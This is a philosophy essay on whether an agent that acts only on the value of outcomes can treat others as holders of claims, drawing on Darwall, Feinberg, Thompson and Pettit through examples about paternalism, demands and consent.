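# Whether an agent that recognizes only value-based reasons can treat others as holders of claims

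## What it is to hold a claim, and the agent in question

In moral and legal philosophy, a claim is a standing that one person has against another, who must treat her in a certain way unless she releases him. A lender has a claim against a borrower, and a patient has one against a surgeon who wants to operate. A good deal of ethics and of the theory of rational choice instead describes an agent that considers what would happen if it took each of its options, then takes the one with the best prospects. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent, human or artificial, can treat other people as holders of claims. The answer matters for consent and for paternalism, which is putting one's own judgment in place of another person's, for her good, in a matter that is hers to decide.

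In *Paternalism and Rights*, Groll (2018) describes Fatima, a woman who loves loud concerts. Her doctors have told her that she may lose all her hearing within the year unless she wears earplugs, but she ignores the warning. On the night of a concert, her friend Rob, who is worried about her, hides her car keys. In the version used here, which adds to Groll's, Rob first offered her earplugs and she said no.

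Most people would take Fatima's "no" as the end of the matter, since it is her hearing. Rob, who cares only about results, takes it as evidence that she will be annoyed if he interferes, and that the music may mean more to her than he had supposed. He adds this to what he knows and works out whether to hide the keys. He may well decide to leave them alone, but it is not obvious that he has then treated the decision as hers.

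### Owing something to someone

A man who promises Stephanie that he will help her move house ought to help her. He also owes it to her, and if he stays in bed he not only does something wrong but wrongs her. A duty of this kind, owed to a particular person, is usually called a directed duty. The example comes from *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* (Jonker 2020).

Many duties concern a person without being directed to her. Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, imagines somebody who asks an unjustly intrusive question and is told a lie. The liar may have good reason to be ashamed, but it would be odd to say that he wronged the questioner. Thompson finds the same contrast in the law. The plaintiff in a civil suit complains that the defendant wronged her, and if she wins, he has to make it good to her. A criminal verdict of "guilty" describes only the defendant. There may be a victim,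 but in the form of the verdict she is only what the offence was committed against, and an old building or a rare bird could take her place.

Lewinsohn discusses a famous example from American tort law. A railroad guard pushed a passenger, who dropped a parcel of fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf at the other end of the platform. Judge Cardozo ruled against her because she had to show that she herself had been wronged, and carelessness toward someone else was not enough, even though it injured her.

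The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld supplied the standard vocabulary in 1913. In the scheme set out in *Hohfeld on Rights*, every legal position that one party holds has a correlative in another party. The correlative of a right in the strict sense, for which Hohfeld thought "claim" the best synonym, is a duty. If X has a claim that Y keep off his land, then Y has a duty to X to keep off, and these are two descriptions of the same relation. A power is an ability to change such relations at will, and its correlative is a liability, the position of someone whose relations another person can change in that way. If X tells Y to come in, X uses a power to end Y's duty to keep off.

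The holder of an ordinary claim has powers over it. *The Nature and Value of Rights* (Feinberg 1970) gives the example of Nip, who holds a claim against Tuck. Tuck has no choice about his duty, but Nip can press the claim, complain if Tuck ignores it, or release him.

This power to release is stronger than merely having one's wishes make a difference, though the two are easy to confuse. In Thompson's examples, a woman called Sylvia might not mind if you do something, or might even hope that you will. He holds that no description of what she wouldn't mind or would like amounts to her having consented to your doing it. His best illustration, in a footnote, is a traditional Jewish wedding. As he describes it, the bride does not sign the marriage contract, but people watch her for signs of despair and call off the wedding if they find any. In a sense everything depends on her will, but she still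 has no power over the proceedings. Rob could treat Fatima the same way, watching her face all evening and acting on what he saw.

Thompson doubts that either Joseph Raz or H. L. A. Hart explains the "to her" in a directed duty by something simpler. On Raz's account, a person has a right when some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason for holding somebody else to be under a duty. If that were enough, an agent that carefully tracked interests would come close to tracking claims. But Thompson cites Frances Kamm's objection that I might have a duty to help you by praying for your recovery even though you have no right that I pray. For you to have a right, your interest has to ground the duty in some special way, and Thompson suspects that this special way already contains the directedness that Raz's account is meant to explain. He has a similar worry about Hart's account, on which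 a duty is directed to whoever can cancel it by choice, since the choice that cancels a duty is consent and consent is itself directed.

### A kindly society without claims

Feinberg asks what a world would lose if nobody in it had rights. He calls this world Nowheresville and makes it as pleasant as he can. Its people are at least as benevolent as we are. They also have duties, but not to each other. Motorists stop at red lights because the law requires it, and when two of them collide, neither has a grievance. They give to charity. They understand desert in a weak sense: if a servant does splendid work, it is fitting for his master to pay him a bonus, but the servant has no complaint if the master doesn't. They make contracts and marry, but they owe all the resulting obligations to God or to a sovereign. A husband who breaks his vow has sinned against God, and his wife cannot complain that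 he wronged her.

Nobody in Nowheresville claims anything. If Smith owes Jones five dollars, any bystander can say that the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones (or someone acting for him) can claim it. People in Nowheresville can only say what belongs to whom, as the bystander does, even in their own affairs.

Feinberg thinks this loss is profound. He says claiming lets people look each other in the eye as equals, and he suggests that human dignity may be nothing more than the recognizable capacity to assert claims. That suggestion is open to doubt. *Claims and self-respect Notes for February 15*, a set of class notes from Pomona College, raises the question of why the ability to criticize wouldn't be enough for self-respect. A Nowheresvillian could presumably tell a careless motorist that he drives badly and keep her self-respect. This seems a fair objection to the link with self-respect,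 but it doesn't affect Feinberg's other point. Anyone can criticize the motorist, but a critic as such cannot release him from anything, and he doesn't have to answer to her in particular. This other point is the one that matters for Rob's case, because a Rob from Nowheresville could still be a very devoted friend.

### The outcome-optimizer

The agent in question is simpler than the people of Nowheresville, who at least have duties. Call it an outcome-optimizer. For each act *a* that it could perform, it considers the possible outcomes *o*. It gives each outcome a probability P(*o* | *a*) of coming about if it does *a*, and a value V(*o*). Then it performs the act with the largest total:

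$$\text{choose the } a \text{ that maximizes } \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,V(o)$$

The agent in question recognizes only value-based reasons for acting. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, finds much the same view in G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica*, where deciding what to do means working out which achievable state of the world is most valuable.

Suppose Rob is in this position, with made-up numbers. The concert is worth 5 to Fatima, deafness would be worth −100, and going tonight without earplugs adds a one-in-ten chance of it. Letting her go scores 5 − 10 = −5. Hiding the keys scores zero, minus any harm in overruling her. If that harm is 4, hiding scores −4 and Rob hides the keys. If it is 6, he leaves them where they are. But if the doctors then revise the risk to 12 percent, letting her go scores −7 and he hides them after all. Her refusal can affect his decision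 only by changing the probabilities (perhaps she knows something about her own ears) or the values (she would hate being overruled).

V could be Rob's own comfort, but it could equally be Fatima's welfare, or everybody's, so none of this makes him cold or selfish. V could also include Fatima's autonomy, and Darwall distinguishes several ways of including it. For a follower of Bentham, running her own life is good for Fatima to the extent that it brings her pleasure. Mill seems to have thought it a part of her happiness. Someone who isn't a utilitarian can count it as a good feature of the world whether or not it benefits her. An outcome-optimizer with values of this last kind might leave people alone nearly all the time, so we can't learn much about whether an agent can treat others as holders of claims by asking whether it is kind or cares about freedom.

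Thinking of Fatima as a chooser with plans of her own is also not enough for Rob to treat her as the holder of a claim. Thompson remarks that two agents who know each other's aims and take them into account have everything game theory needs, yet each can still regard the other as just a complicated part of its surroundings.

When autonomy is simply a good feature of outcomes, the reasons it gives are agent-neutral, meaning the same for everyone. If it is good that Fatima decides for herself, a stranger has the same reason as Rob to bring that about. An agent-relative reason refers back to the agent, as in "do not break your own promise". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reasons for Action* counts three main, mutually incompatible ways of drawing this distinction. The version here is roughly Darwall's. In his test case, B will interfere with C unless B is shocked by seeing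 you interfere with A. There will be one interference whatever you do, so the badness of interference gives you no reason, on balance, to hold back. But A's claim gives you a reason, because it is a claim that you not interfere with him. Thompson gives a similar case, in which killing Sylvia would save several people from being murdered by a tyrant, but is still wrong according to common sense.

Agent-relativity isn't enough for a claim, though. Reasons of prudence are agent-relative, but nobody else can demand that I be prudent. For Darwall, a claim also requires that someone have the authority to demand the act. He calls a reason that exists only because of such authority a second-personal reason.

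### How much "value" covers

Some of the dispute depends on what counts as a value-based reason. On the narrow reading, such reasons come only from the value of outcomes. Kiesewetter (2022), in *Are All Practical Reasons Based on Value?*, cites Barry Maguire, who holds that a reason for an option is a fact about its promoting some valuable state of affairs, and Roger Crisp, who holds that there can be no reason to do what benefits nobody. On the wide reading, value can also give reasons in other ways. Going hiking with friends can be good in itself, apart from its outcomes, and some valuable things may call for respect rather than promotion. Raz is the leading proponent of the wide reading. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, adopts his view that reasons in general depend on value and tries to extend it to obligations. She doubts that obligations are simply stronger reasons,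 since breaking a promise can be trivial.

The outcome-optimizer is narrow by definition. An argument against it may therefore not apply to Raz's sort of agent, and a defence of that agent may not extend to the outcome-optimizer. The word "value" can also mislead, since Darwall himself is willing to call the dignity of persons a kind of value, in a broad enough sense.

Kiesewetter thinks the wide reading fails too, at least when the reason for an act has to come from the value of that very act. He imagines promising his children a liquorice stick to avoid drama on the way to nursery school, though he knows they don't like liquorice. Buying it may do them no good, but they can still demand it. Anyone who replies that keeping a promise is good in itself has to say what is good about it. Keeping a promise often preserves trust, but not when nobody trusted the promisor. The only good-making feature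 Kiesewetter can find in every case of keeping a valid promise is that doing so fulfils an obligation. Since an obligation consists partly of a reason to act, the goodness of fulfilling it cannot explain that reason. He argues the same way about a captain's order to put on rain gear when no rain is coming, and about using another man's bicycle without his consent.

He acknowledges that the argument relies on common-sense morality, so a consequentialist who is ready to revise common sense can reject it. He also grants that it doesn't apply to indirect views, which locate the value in a rule or a motive instead of in each act.

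### Conforming to a claim and recognizing it

Suppose that Rob leaves the keys on the hook because he has weighed the values at stake and found that they favour her. He has conformed to her claim, which only means that he has done what it requires, for whatever reason. He would also have conformed to it if he had left the keys there because he forgot about the concert.

Or Rob may have stopped weighing his reasons when Fatima said no. He then treats her refusal as a reason not to act on some of his other reasons, which is what Raz calls an exclusionary reason. This is a real difference, but it may have little to do with Fatima's standing. Rob might exclude those reasons because he has noticed that he always weighs them badly when a friend is involved. Similarly, the husband in Nowheresville can regard his marriage vow as beyond reconsideration and still owe his wife nothing.

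Rob may instead have left the keys because the decision was hers, in which case he recognizes her claim. He takes her to have the authority to settle the matter, and himself to be answerable to her if he overrides her. Groll treats rights, authority, sovereignty and valid demands as a family of concepts that imply each other. He also thinks the claim at stake is wider than a claim to the keys. In a variant of the story, the car belongs to Rob, and he hides his own keys so that Fatima can't take it. Groll argues that Rob still wrongs her, because a competent adult has a right to be the only one who acts solely for her own good. Many people will find that too strong, but even those who reject it can accept that in the original story Rob had a claim of Fatima's to respect.

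An agent can recognize a claim and still not conform to it. People break promises they know they owe to someone, sometimes for good reasons, and they show that they recognize the claim by how they treat that person afterwards.

The keys stay on the hook in all three versions, so we have to tell the versions apart by how Rob responds to consent and refusal. If Fatima says "fine, hide them", a Rob who recognizes her claim gains a permission he lacked before, whereas an outcome-optimizer learns something about how she will take it. If she refuses, we can raise the stakes, as with the 12 percent, and see whether her "no" still holds and on what grounds.

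Feinberg illustrates apology with a small boy who has kicked his brother. The boy is willing to say sorry to his father but resents having to say it to his brother, because that would admit that his brother is someone he can wrong. Similarly, if Rob hid the keys and regrets it, he might be sorry that the evening turned out badly, or he might feel he owes Fatima an apology.

The remaining test is accountability, or whether Rob has to answer to Fatima when she asks what he thought he was doing. Darwall told Richard Marshall in an interview that the person owed the duty can forgive him at her discretion, a standing that other people lack. An outcome-optimizer will give Fatima an explanation when doing so does some good.

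## Darwall's case that value cannot supply the authority to demand

An outcome-optimizer will explain itself to Fatima when doing so does some good. Darwall thinks this could never make it accountable to her, because no fact about what would be good can give one person the authority to demand something of another. He argues this in his book *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), and much of the later discussion starts from its example of a man standing on somebody's foot.

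### Two reasons to move a foot

Schaab (2022), in *Moral Obligation*, calls the man Arnold and the woman whose foot he is standing on Bella. Bella could get Arnold to see that she is in pain. If he has any sympathy, he will want the pain to stop and will regard it as a bad state of affairs that there is reason to end. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, points out that this reason is agent-neutral. It applies to anyone who could get Arnold's foot off hers, and Arnold just happens to be very well placed to do so. Bella doesn't have to speak to him. She could grimace or whimper, since he only needs to know that she is in pain. Schaab notes that the same reason would favour Arnold's staying where he is if that would somehow reduce the number of trodden feet in the world.

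Or Bella could tell him to get off. She might demand this as the person whose foot it is, as a member of a moral community whose members hold each other to not stepping on people's feet, or as both. Darwall compares these two kinds of standing with Locke's state of nature, in which everyone may punish a wrong but only the victim, or someone acting for her, can exact compensation. Either way, the reason Bella gives Arnold concerns him and his relations to other people. He can accept it only if he accepts that she has the authority to make the demand, and therefore that she will have grounds for complaint if he stays put.

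A decent Arnold has both reasons, and in practice either would probably move him. To separate them, Darwall imagines a man who scrupulously keeps off other people's feet because he accepts a rule against stepping on them. This man may think the rule outweighs everything else, or he may treat it as an exclusionary reason and refuse to weigh it against anything. But he denies that anyone, even God, has the standing to demand that he follow it. Darwall says that such a man, who respects the rule but not the people it protects, can't consistently think that anyone has a right to have him keep off their feet.

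His attitude to the rule is similar to most people's attitude to logic. Reason requires us not to contradict ourselves, but other people ordinarily have no standing to demand that we comply. Two people who are working something out together may have that standing, but Darwall thinks it comes from their joint undertaking, not from logic. An agent can therefore be perfectly reliable and refuse every trade-off without recognizing Bella's authority to make her demand.

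### The circle

Darwall's other main example is a sergeant who orders her platoon to fall in. Soldiers can have various reasons for doing what a sergeant wants. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a sergeant who loves watching his men exercise, so that their push-ups would please him. But an order is supposed to give soldiers a reason that would not exist without the sergeant's authority to issue it. That authority must be genuine. In the reviewer's example, a Red Army sergeant gives no such reason to a White private.

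Darwall defines four concepts together. For two people A and B, they come to this:

- A has practical authority over B if and only if B has a second-personal reason to comply with A's valid demands and is responsible to A for complying.
- A valid demand is one that someone with practical authority over B is entitled to make of him, so that he has a second-personal reason to comply and some responsibility to that person for doing so.
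- A second-personal reason is one that consists in, or derives from, a valid demand of this kind.
- B is responsible, or accountable, to A if and only if A has the authority to make some valid demand of B.

Each definition uses the others, so they form a circle. In *Authority and second-personal reasons for acting*, Darwall (2010) holds that each of the four notions entails the other three, and that no proposition from outside the circle can entail one inside it. He had already concluded from this, in the paper on law, that premises about which states of the world would be desirable cannot convincingly support a thesis about rights or obligations.

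Darwall objects to deriving authority from the value of outcomes, but he doesn't reject everything utilitarians believe. In an interview with Dall'Agnol (2006), *Morality from the Second-Person Standpoint*, he allows that someone could argue for a form of rule utilitarianism from inside the circle. The argument would start from the premise that people have equal authority to make demands of each other, and add that what they can demand is equal attention to their preferences. He doesn't say that this argument would convince anyone.

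### Why value is the wrong kind of reason

It might do a nervous climber a great deal of good to believe that her rope is sound. This is a reason to wish she believed it, and perhaps to distract her from looking at the frayed part, but it has no bearing on whether the rope will hold. Philosophers call it the wrong kind of reason for a belief. Darwall thinks that the value of outcomes is the wrong kind of reason for attributing authority to somebody, and his argument goes roughly like this:

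1. To hold Arnold accountable for staying on Bella's foot is to treat somebody (Bella, or people in general) as having the authority to demand that he move.
2. So whatever justifies holding him accountable, as opposed to making it a useful thing to do, has to show that somebody has this authority.
3. The value of an outcome is a reason to want that outcome and to bring it about.
4. If things would go better with Bella having the authority, that is a reason to want her to have it, and to encourage people to treat her as having it.
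5. Someone can accept this reason in full and still deny, without contradicting himself, that she has the authority.
6. So the value of outcomes doesn't show that she has it, and cannot justify holding Arnold accountable.

Suppose a village would be much healthier if its doctor had the authority to order people to stop smoking. The villagers then have a reason to wish she had it, and maybe to vote to give it to her. But if she orders a man to put out his pipe before any such vote, he can agree with her about the health benefits and still ask what gives her the authority to order him.

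Darwall credits this idea to P. F. Strawson's writing on blame and resentment, although Miller (2014), in *“Freedom and Resentment” and Consequentialism*, denies that Strawson held it. Darwall also traces it to H. A. Prichard, who had accused moral philosophers in general of trying to justify obligation with the wrong sort of reasons. He told Dall'Agnol that even Scanlon's contractualism, which appeals to the value for us of relations of mutual respect, as in friendship, is open to this objection. Scanlon's appeal is very different from adding up welfare, so Darwall evidently means his argument to apply to much more than crude utilitarianism.

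A believer in value is most likely to object to step 3. *How to Overcome Strawson's Point*, a 2013 defence of a contractualism founded on value, argues that Darwall wrongly assumes all values are "world regarding", meaning that they concern only what makes the world go best. If some values are second-personal, a morality founded on one of them needn't make the mistake Darwall describes. The outcome-optimizer can't use this reply, because it recognizes only values that attach to states of the world. The reply may be right on the wide reading of value-based reasons, on which value can also call for respect, but its defenders must then say what a second-personal value is and how it differs from the authority it is supposed to explain.

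### The Moorean picture

The argument so far is about justification. Darwall also has an argument about how an agent reasons when deciding what to do, which bears more directly on agents like Rob.

Darwall's argument starts from belief. If Bella tells Arnold that it is raining, she gives him a reason to believe it. But he has that reason only as long as he thinks she is a reliable witness, and he loses it if she turns out to have been indoors all day with the curtains drawn. Beliefs have to fit the world, and what people tell us matters to the extent that it helps with that. Darwall therefore says that no reasons for belief are second-personal "all the way down". Nor can anyone reason her way into a belief because it would be nice to have.

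Darwall finds in Moore a picture of an agent who looks for the act with the best results, and on this picture action works the way belief does. The agent's preferences are in effect its opinions about how good various possible states of the world are, and it tries to be right about an order of value that doesn't depend on anyone's say-so. Such an agent would find it psychologically impossible to act for any reason other than the value of what would result, just as the rest of us can't believe something because believing it would be pleasant.

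Suppose Arnold is an agent of this kind, and he is standing on Bella's boot in a crowded train. Moving would mean letting go of the rail, which would harm him by 4 units. If the boot is thin enough for her to feel his weight, the pain harms her by 10 units. He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she feels anything, so the expected harm of staying is 2, and he stays. Then she says "Get off my foot". People who say this are usually in pain, so he raises the chance to 90 percent. The expected harm of staying is now 9, and he moves. But if he knows that Bella complains about everything, her words may raise the chance only to 30 percent. The expected harm of staying is then 3, still less than 4, so he stays.

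Writing *D* for the fact that she has made the demand, he now ranks his options by

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a, D)\,V(o)$$

The demand enters this sum only as information. If he already knew exactly how she felt, and her speaking up doesn't change what will happen, then P(*o* | *a*, *D*) equals P(*o* | *a*) for every outcome and her demand makes no difference. Her speaking up may well change what will happen, since people get angrier when someone ignores them, but he would take a dog's growl into account in the same way.

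On Darwall's view, this Arnold has misunderstood what she is doing. Because it is her foot, she can demand that he get off it even if she feels nothing, so her demand doesn't depend on how reliably she reports her own pain. Darwall borrows Hobbes's distinction between command and counsel. An adviser makes a claim on your beliefs about what you have reason to do, and you may discount the advice if you think the adviser has poor judgment. Someone with authority makes a claim on your conduct. A Moorean agent can take counsel, but it has to treat every command as counsel too.

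Darwall says that once we make demands on each other, we can see that the Moorean picture is wrong. When Bella demands that Arnold move, she presupposes that he could do so simply because he accepts her authority. Darwall draws on Gary Watson's idea of "constraints of moral address", which holds that it makes sense to address a demand to someone only if we assume he can accept it and act on it. Darwall even says that anyone who considers a demand already acknowledges the other person's authority to make it.

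That last step seems too quick. The Arnold on the train considers Bella's words carefully, but as a sign of the state of her toes. Her demand presupposes that he can act on her authority, and if he really is a Moorean agent, that presupposition is false. Darwall has established that people who make demands can't consistently apply the Moorean picture to those they make them of, but not that the picture fits nobody. If it does fit some agent, his view has the awkward consequence that demanding something of that agent would be a kind of mistake, even though telling it how you feel may work extremely well.

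### Moving the value up a level

A consequentialist will probably reply that we shouldn't assess demands one at a time. *Non-Consequentialism Demystified* (Nye, Plunkett and Ku 2015) describes indirect theories, on which the moral status of an act depends on the goodness of the outcomes of something else, such as everyone's accepting a certain set of rules. On such a theory, Bella may demand that Arnold move because a practice in which people can demand this has better results than one in which they can't. People in the practice don't have to calculate those results themselves.

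Darwall thinks this only postpones the difficulty. The practice's good results are a reason to want the practice, and to want people to believe that Bella has authority over her own foot, but they aren't a reason to think that belief true. If someone inside the practice asks why he should be accountable to Bella, telling him that it is useful for people to think they should be doesn't answer his question. Norms for desire settle what is desirable, but whether someone is culpable depends on norms for blame, and this difference remains when we evaluate whole practices instead of single acts.

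Lott (2015), in *Morality, Accountability and the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, holds that Darwall's argument fails as it stands against indirect consequentialism because it confuses being right to establish a practice with having a right to establish it. In the smoking case, the villagers could be right to give their doctor the power simply because no alternative would be better. Whether they have a right to give it to her is a separate question, and it isn't obvious that an indirect consequentialist has to answer it first.

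The example of referees supports Lott's view. A referee can send a player off because the rules allow it, and football has such rules because it would be a worse game without them. Nobody concludes from this that referees only seem to have authority. But the players chose to play, whereas Arnold never agreed to anything with Bella. Someone who has not joined the game can still ask why its being good for everybody should make him answerable to anyone in it, which is roughly the question Darwall started with. Lott considers two ways to strengthen Darwall's argument and finds one more promising than the other, but neither convincing.

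The indirect theory may therefore survive, but it helps the outcome-optimizer less than it might seem to, because the theory is about practices and that agent chooses acts. The agent could approve of the practice, campaign for it and teach it to children. But when Bella tells it to move, it will still decide by what moving would achieve.

### What could stand behind authority

Defining four concepts in terms of each other seems harmless, since Hohfeld's claims and duties are also defined that way and nobody objects. The doubtful step is the inference that premises outside the circle cannot support a conclusion inside it because they cannot entail one. A man's behaviour can be excellent evidence that he is in pain, even though no description of it entails that he is. Similarly, water is H₂O, even though nothing about hydrogen and oxygen entails, by the meanings of the words alone, that a glass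 contains water. Moore argued in a similar way that goodness could not be any natural property, and critics made much the same reply to him. So the circle alone doesn't rule out value as the source of authority. If anything does, it is the wrong-kind-of-reason argument, which at least gives a specific reason to think that value is unsuited to be that source.

Darwall leaves room for reasons that "stand behind or justify" authority, such as a grown woman's authority over her own diet. These reasons can't always be further authorities. A sergeant gets her authority from the army, and the army gets its authority from the state, but this can't go on forever. Appealing to God doesn't obviously help, because a command to obey binds only those over whom the commander already has authority. Darwall uses a related point against Samuel Pufendorf, who derived all obligation from God's commands. *Darwall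 on Second-Personal Ethics* (Stern 2014) reports his argument that if God's authority over us is to be legitimate, Pufendorf must in the end allow that we have authority over ourselves, and so over each other. Stern rejects this argument in a separate paper, *Divine Commands and Secular Demands*.

Darwall's explanation of authority ends with a capacity. He told Dall'Agnol that persons share a basic authority simply because they are capable of entering into relations of mutual accountability. Whether this capacity can support that authority is a question about rational agency. But a capacity isn't an authority, so even on Darwall's view, what explains authority need not itself be authoritative. He can fairly reply that this is a capacity for accountability, and so belongs in the circle. By the same reasoning, a value could also belong there if accountability were part of what is valued. Mutual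 respect between people who answer to each other might be such a value, but Fatima's hearing clearly isn't.

In an objection that Peter (2015) discusses in *Second-personal Reason-giving*, David Enoch accepts that requests and commands seem to give reasons in some special way, but thinks we can explain this without second-personal reasons. He finds it suspicious that a demand should create a reason from nothing, and thinks it only triggers a reason that already existed. Drivers have a standing reason to stop if somebody starts to cross, and a pedestrian who steps into the road triggers it. Similarly, you have a standing reason to read a colleague's draft if she asks you to, and her request triggers it. Peter grants that the foot example may be a case of this kind, and keeps a role for second-personal reasons only where other reasons leave it uncertain how we ought to act.

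Enoch may well be right that words can give someone a new reason only by triggering a standing one. Triggering explains how Bella's words can change what Arnold has reason to do, but not why he should answer to her. The scrupulous man who follows the rule about feet could have a standing reason to move whenever somebody asks him to, and still deny that he owes anyone an account if he doesn't. Triggering also leaves open whether the standing reason comes from value.

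### Claims before demands

In 2007 the journal *Ethics* published a symposium on the book, with papers by Christine Korsgaard, R. Jay Wallace and Gary Watson and a reply from Darwall. Lott notes that none of the three critics took up the argument against consequentialism. They disagree with Darwall on other points, and how these bear on value is not obvious.

Schaab lists Watson's paper among those that connect the problem of obligation with a challenge from Elizabeth Anscombe. She argued in 1958 that the idea of moral obligation makes sense only if morality is a kind of law, and that a law needs a lawgiver. She concluded that people who no longer believe in God should give the idea up. Darwall answers that the moral community can take God's place. Actual communities have demanded terrible things and failed to demand decent ones, so he appeals to what the community's members could legitimately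 demand. Stern wonders whether an ideal demand can create an actual obligation, any more than a hypothetical contract can bind someone who never signed it, and he suspects that Darwall's ideal community may really be God.

Wallace criticizes Darwall's order of explanation. People had an obligation not to enslave others whether or not anyone was demanding that they stop, and it seems that such a demand would be warranted because the obligation already existed. On Wallace's own account, one person's claim against another comes first, and the authority to press the claim derives from it. He thinks someone can wrong another person without flouting any demand. In Stern's summary, Darwall replies that Wallace himself gives the victim a privileged basis for complaint that makes blame legitimate, and that blaming someone already assumes an authority to demand. Schaab defends Darwall on the point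 about slavery, arguing that what matters is what people can legitimately demand, not what they actually demand, and that the standards of legitimacy belong to the practice of making demands and don't precede it.

For an outcome-optimizer, this disagreement matters less than what the two sides share. As Schaab describes them, Wallace and his ally Ariel Zylberman agree with Darwall that a reason based on outcomes does not amount to an obligation, and that the good effects of blaming someone are the wrong kind of reason for blaming him. But Wallace's view might make it easier for an unusual sort of agent to recognize claims. If claims exist before anyone presses them, an agent could find out about them much as it finds out about other facts. Schaab counts something like this against the view, because it makes the moral relations between people part of a reality that our actions merely reflect.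 Even so, the agent would have to act on a claim directly, without first asking what honouring it would bring about.

Stern offers a counterexample that comes closer to restoring a role for value. Suppose that Arnold won't move, Bella is in agony, and a passer-by could easily get him off her. Most people would say that the passer-by is obliged to help, and the natural explanation is that Bella is suffering. Darwall seems unable to accept this explanation, since he holds that obligations require second-personal reasons and that suffering by itself doesn't supply one. He could answer that Bella would rightly resent the passer-by for walking on, and therefore has the standing to demand his help. Stern replies that the passer-by is obliged because he would wrong her by walking on, and that any demand she can make rests on this. Stern also argues that his dog's suffering can oblige him to take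 her to the vet, although she can't demand anything. Darwall has to say that the moral community makes the demand on her behalf, which Stern finds rather implausible.

The example, especially the case of the dog, counts against Darwall's insistence on demands, but it is less clear that it supports an appeal to outcomes. If the passer-by is obliged to help Bella only because her pain is a bad state of affairs, his obligation to her should end as soon as he hears of two people in similar agony further down the platform. Perhaps he should go to them, but he would still seem to owe Bella something, even if only an explanation. Stern's idea of wronging her fits this better than an appeal to the amount of pain.

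### Having the concept and acting on it

Darwall's thesis about the circle concerns which propositions follow from which, not what an agent is able to do. It allows that an outcome-optimizer could understand perfectly well what authority is. Darwall says that Hume's "sensible knave" and Hobbes's "fool", two stock figures who see no reason to be just when injustice would benefit them, can accept his whole analysis of moral obligation. They agree that morality purports to give people reasons but deny that those reasons are real.

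An outcome-optimizer could also keep accurate track of who has authority over what, and it might even believe that the authority is genuine. But it could not move its foot for the reason that Bella has the authority to demand it, because by definition it responds only to the value of outcomes. This would be true even if Darwall's circle of concepts could be entered from outside. An agent that could act on authority would have to be a different agent, and Darwall's argument about concepts gives no reason to think that such an agent is hard to find.

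Pauer-Studer (2010), in *The Moral Standpoint*, quotes Darwall's remark, in his reply to the symposium, that moral reasoning has to be governed by a formal principle like Kant's categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on principles that we could will everyone to act on. She objects that an individual can apply this test without anyone's help. We do have to credit people with certain abilities before we can blame them, but she doesn't think this shows that their own reasoning must be second-personal. If she is right, an agent that recognizes claims may not need any special method of deliberation. But it would need to accept that some matters are for other people to settle, and that it answers to them if it settles those matters itself. The outcome-optimizing Arnold could sincerely tell Bella that she has every right to order him off her foot, and still treat the matter as his to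 settle by staying there while he works out whether moving would be best.

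## Respecting claims because a policy of respecting them does most good

Many consequentialists would find this Arnold as exasperating as Darwall does. Someone who works out the balance of good every time a stranger tells him to move makes life worse for the people around him, which is bad by his own standard. An agent who cares only about results may therefore have excellent reasons to stop calculating them in some matters and let the person whose foot or hearing is at stake decide. Brandt (1984), in *Utilitarianism and Moral Rights*, remarks that most utilitarians, including Mill, have seen no incompatibility between their theory and moral rights.

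### Security and recalculation

Pettit (1988), in *The Consequentialist Can Recognise Rights*, argues from goods that people can enjoy only if others don't keep reconsidering whether to respect their claims. The argument has five steps when applied to Rob and Fatima.

1. It is good for Fatima to be secure against interference in matters like her own hearing, and anyone who wants good results should want this one.
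2. She is secure only if Rob would leave her alone in a range of situations, including some in which interfering looked better to him.
3. If Rob reconsiders each time, she is safe only while his sums happen to favour her. That isn't security, even if they favour her every time.
4. So Rob cannot give her this good while he goes on recalculating.
5. If the good matters enough, he has a reason, of the only kind he recognizes, to bind himself so that he no longer weighs up whether to interfere.

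Nothing in this requires Rob to believe in authority, or in any reason that doesn't come from value.

Pettit (2024) describes such goods more fully in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*. An air conditioner keeps a room comfortable today, and would also have done so if the weather had been different. He thinks people can provide something similar for each other. If a colleague helps you move into your new flat only to win favour, you get just his help, whereas if he is a friend, you also get someone who would have come when it was inconvenient or when you were being less charming than usual. On this account, respect means letting people make their own decisions across an especially wide range of circumstances.

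A good such as respect is hard to provide by aiming at it as a result. In *A Morality Fit for Humans*, Pettit (2023) says that to give someone respect you have to leave the decision to her because she is a distinct, autonomous person, just as to give someone fidelity you have to keep your promise because you made it. If Rob leaves the keys alone out of general benevolence, he may do Fatima a lot of good, but he doesn't give her respect. The difficulty is therefore not just that calculating takes time. If Rob did give her respect in Pettit's sense, he would be acting on something close to the reason that distinguishes recognizing a claim from merely conforming to it.

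One might object that Rob can choose to leave the keys on the hook but can't choose to do it out of respect, because his motives aren't up to him at that moment. Pettit replies that Rob can choose to attend to what would matter to a respectful friend and act on it. He can also cultivate a respectful disposition over the years, and will have a consequentialist reason to do so.

Other consequentialists have reached similar conclusions by separating the standard that makes an act or policy right from the thoughts an agent should have when acting. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that the end which makes acts right need not be the end we consciously aim at. R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into an everyday, intuitive level, at which people follow firm principles, including principles about rights, and a critical level, at which they choose those principles for their consequences.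 Peter Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" can be wholeheartedly devoted to his wife without calculating anything, provided he would change his way of life if he came to believe it was not for the best. L. W. Sumner applied the idea directly to rights in *The Moral Foundation of Rights* (1987), arguing that a person has a moral right if the consequences justify a policy of recognizing it in a society's rules.

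### A clinic with a hundred patients

An invented example shows how much such a policy depends on what people know. A clinic sees 100 patients a year, and each visit is worth 10 units of good. Five of the patients refuse a treatment that would help them. The director could override them by adding the drug to their drips, gaining 20 units for each patient, or 100 in all. But if people find out that she does this, 15 patients will stay away, losing 150 units.

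| Director's policy | If patients know | If patients don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Honour refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Override refusals | 950 | 1,100 |

If patients will know, she should honour refusals. If they won't, she should override them. When she is unsure, and *p* is the chance that they find out, overriding does better in expectation whenever

$$1100 - 150p > 1000, \quad \text{that is, whenever } p < \tfrac{2}{3}$$

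So she should override even if she thinks exposure is more likely than not, which gives the five who said no rather weak protection.

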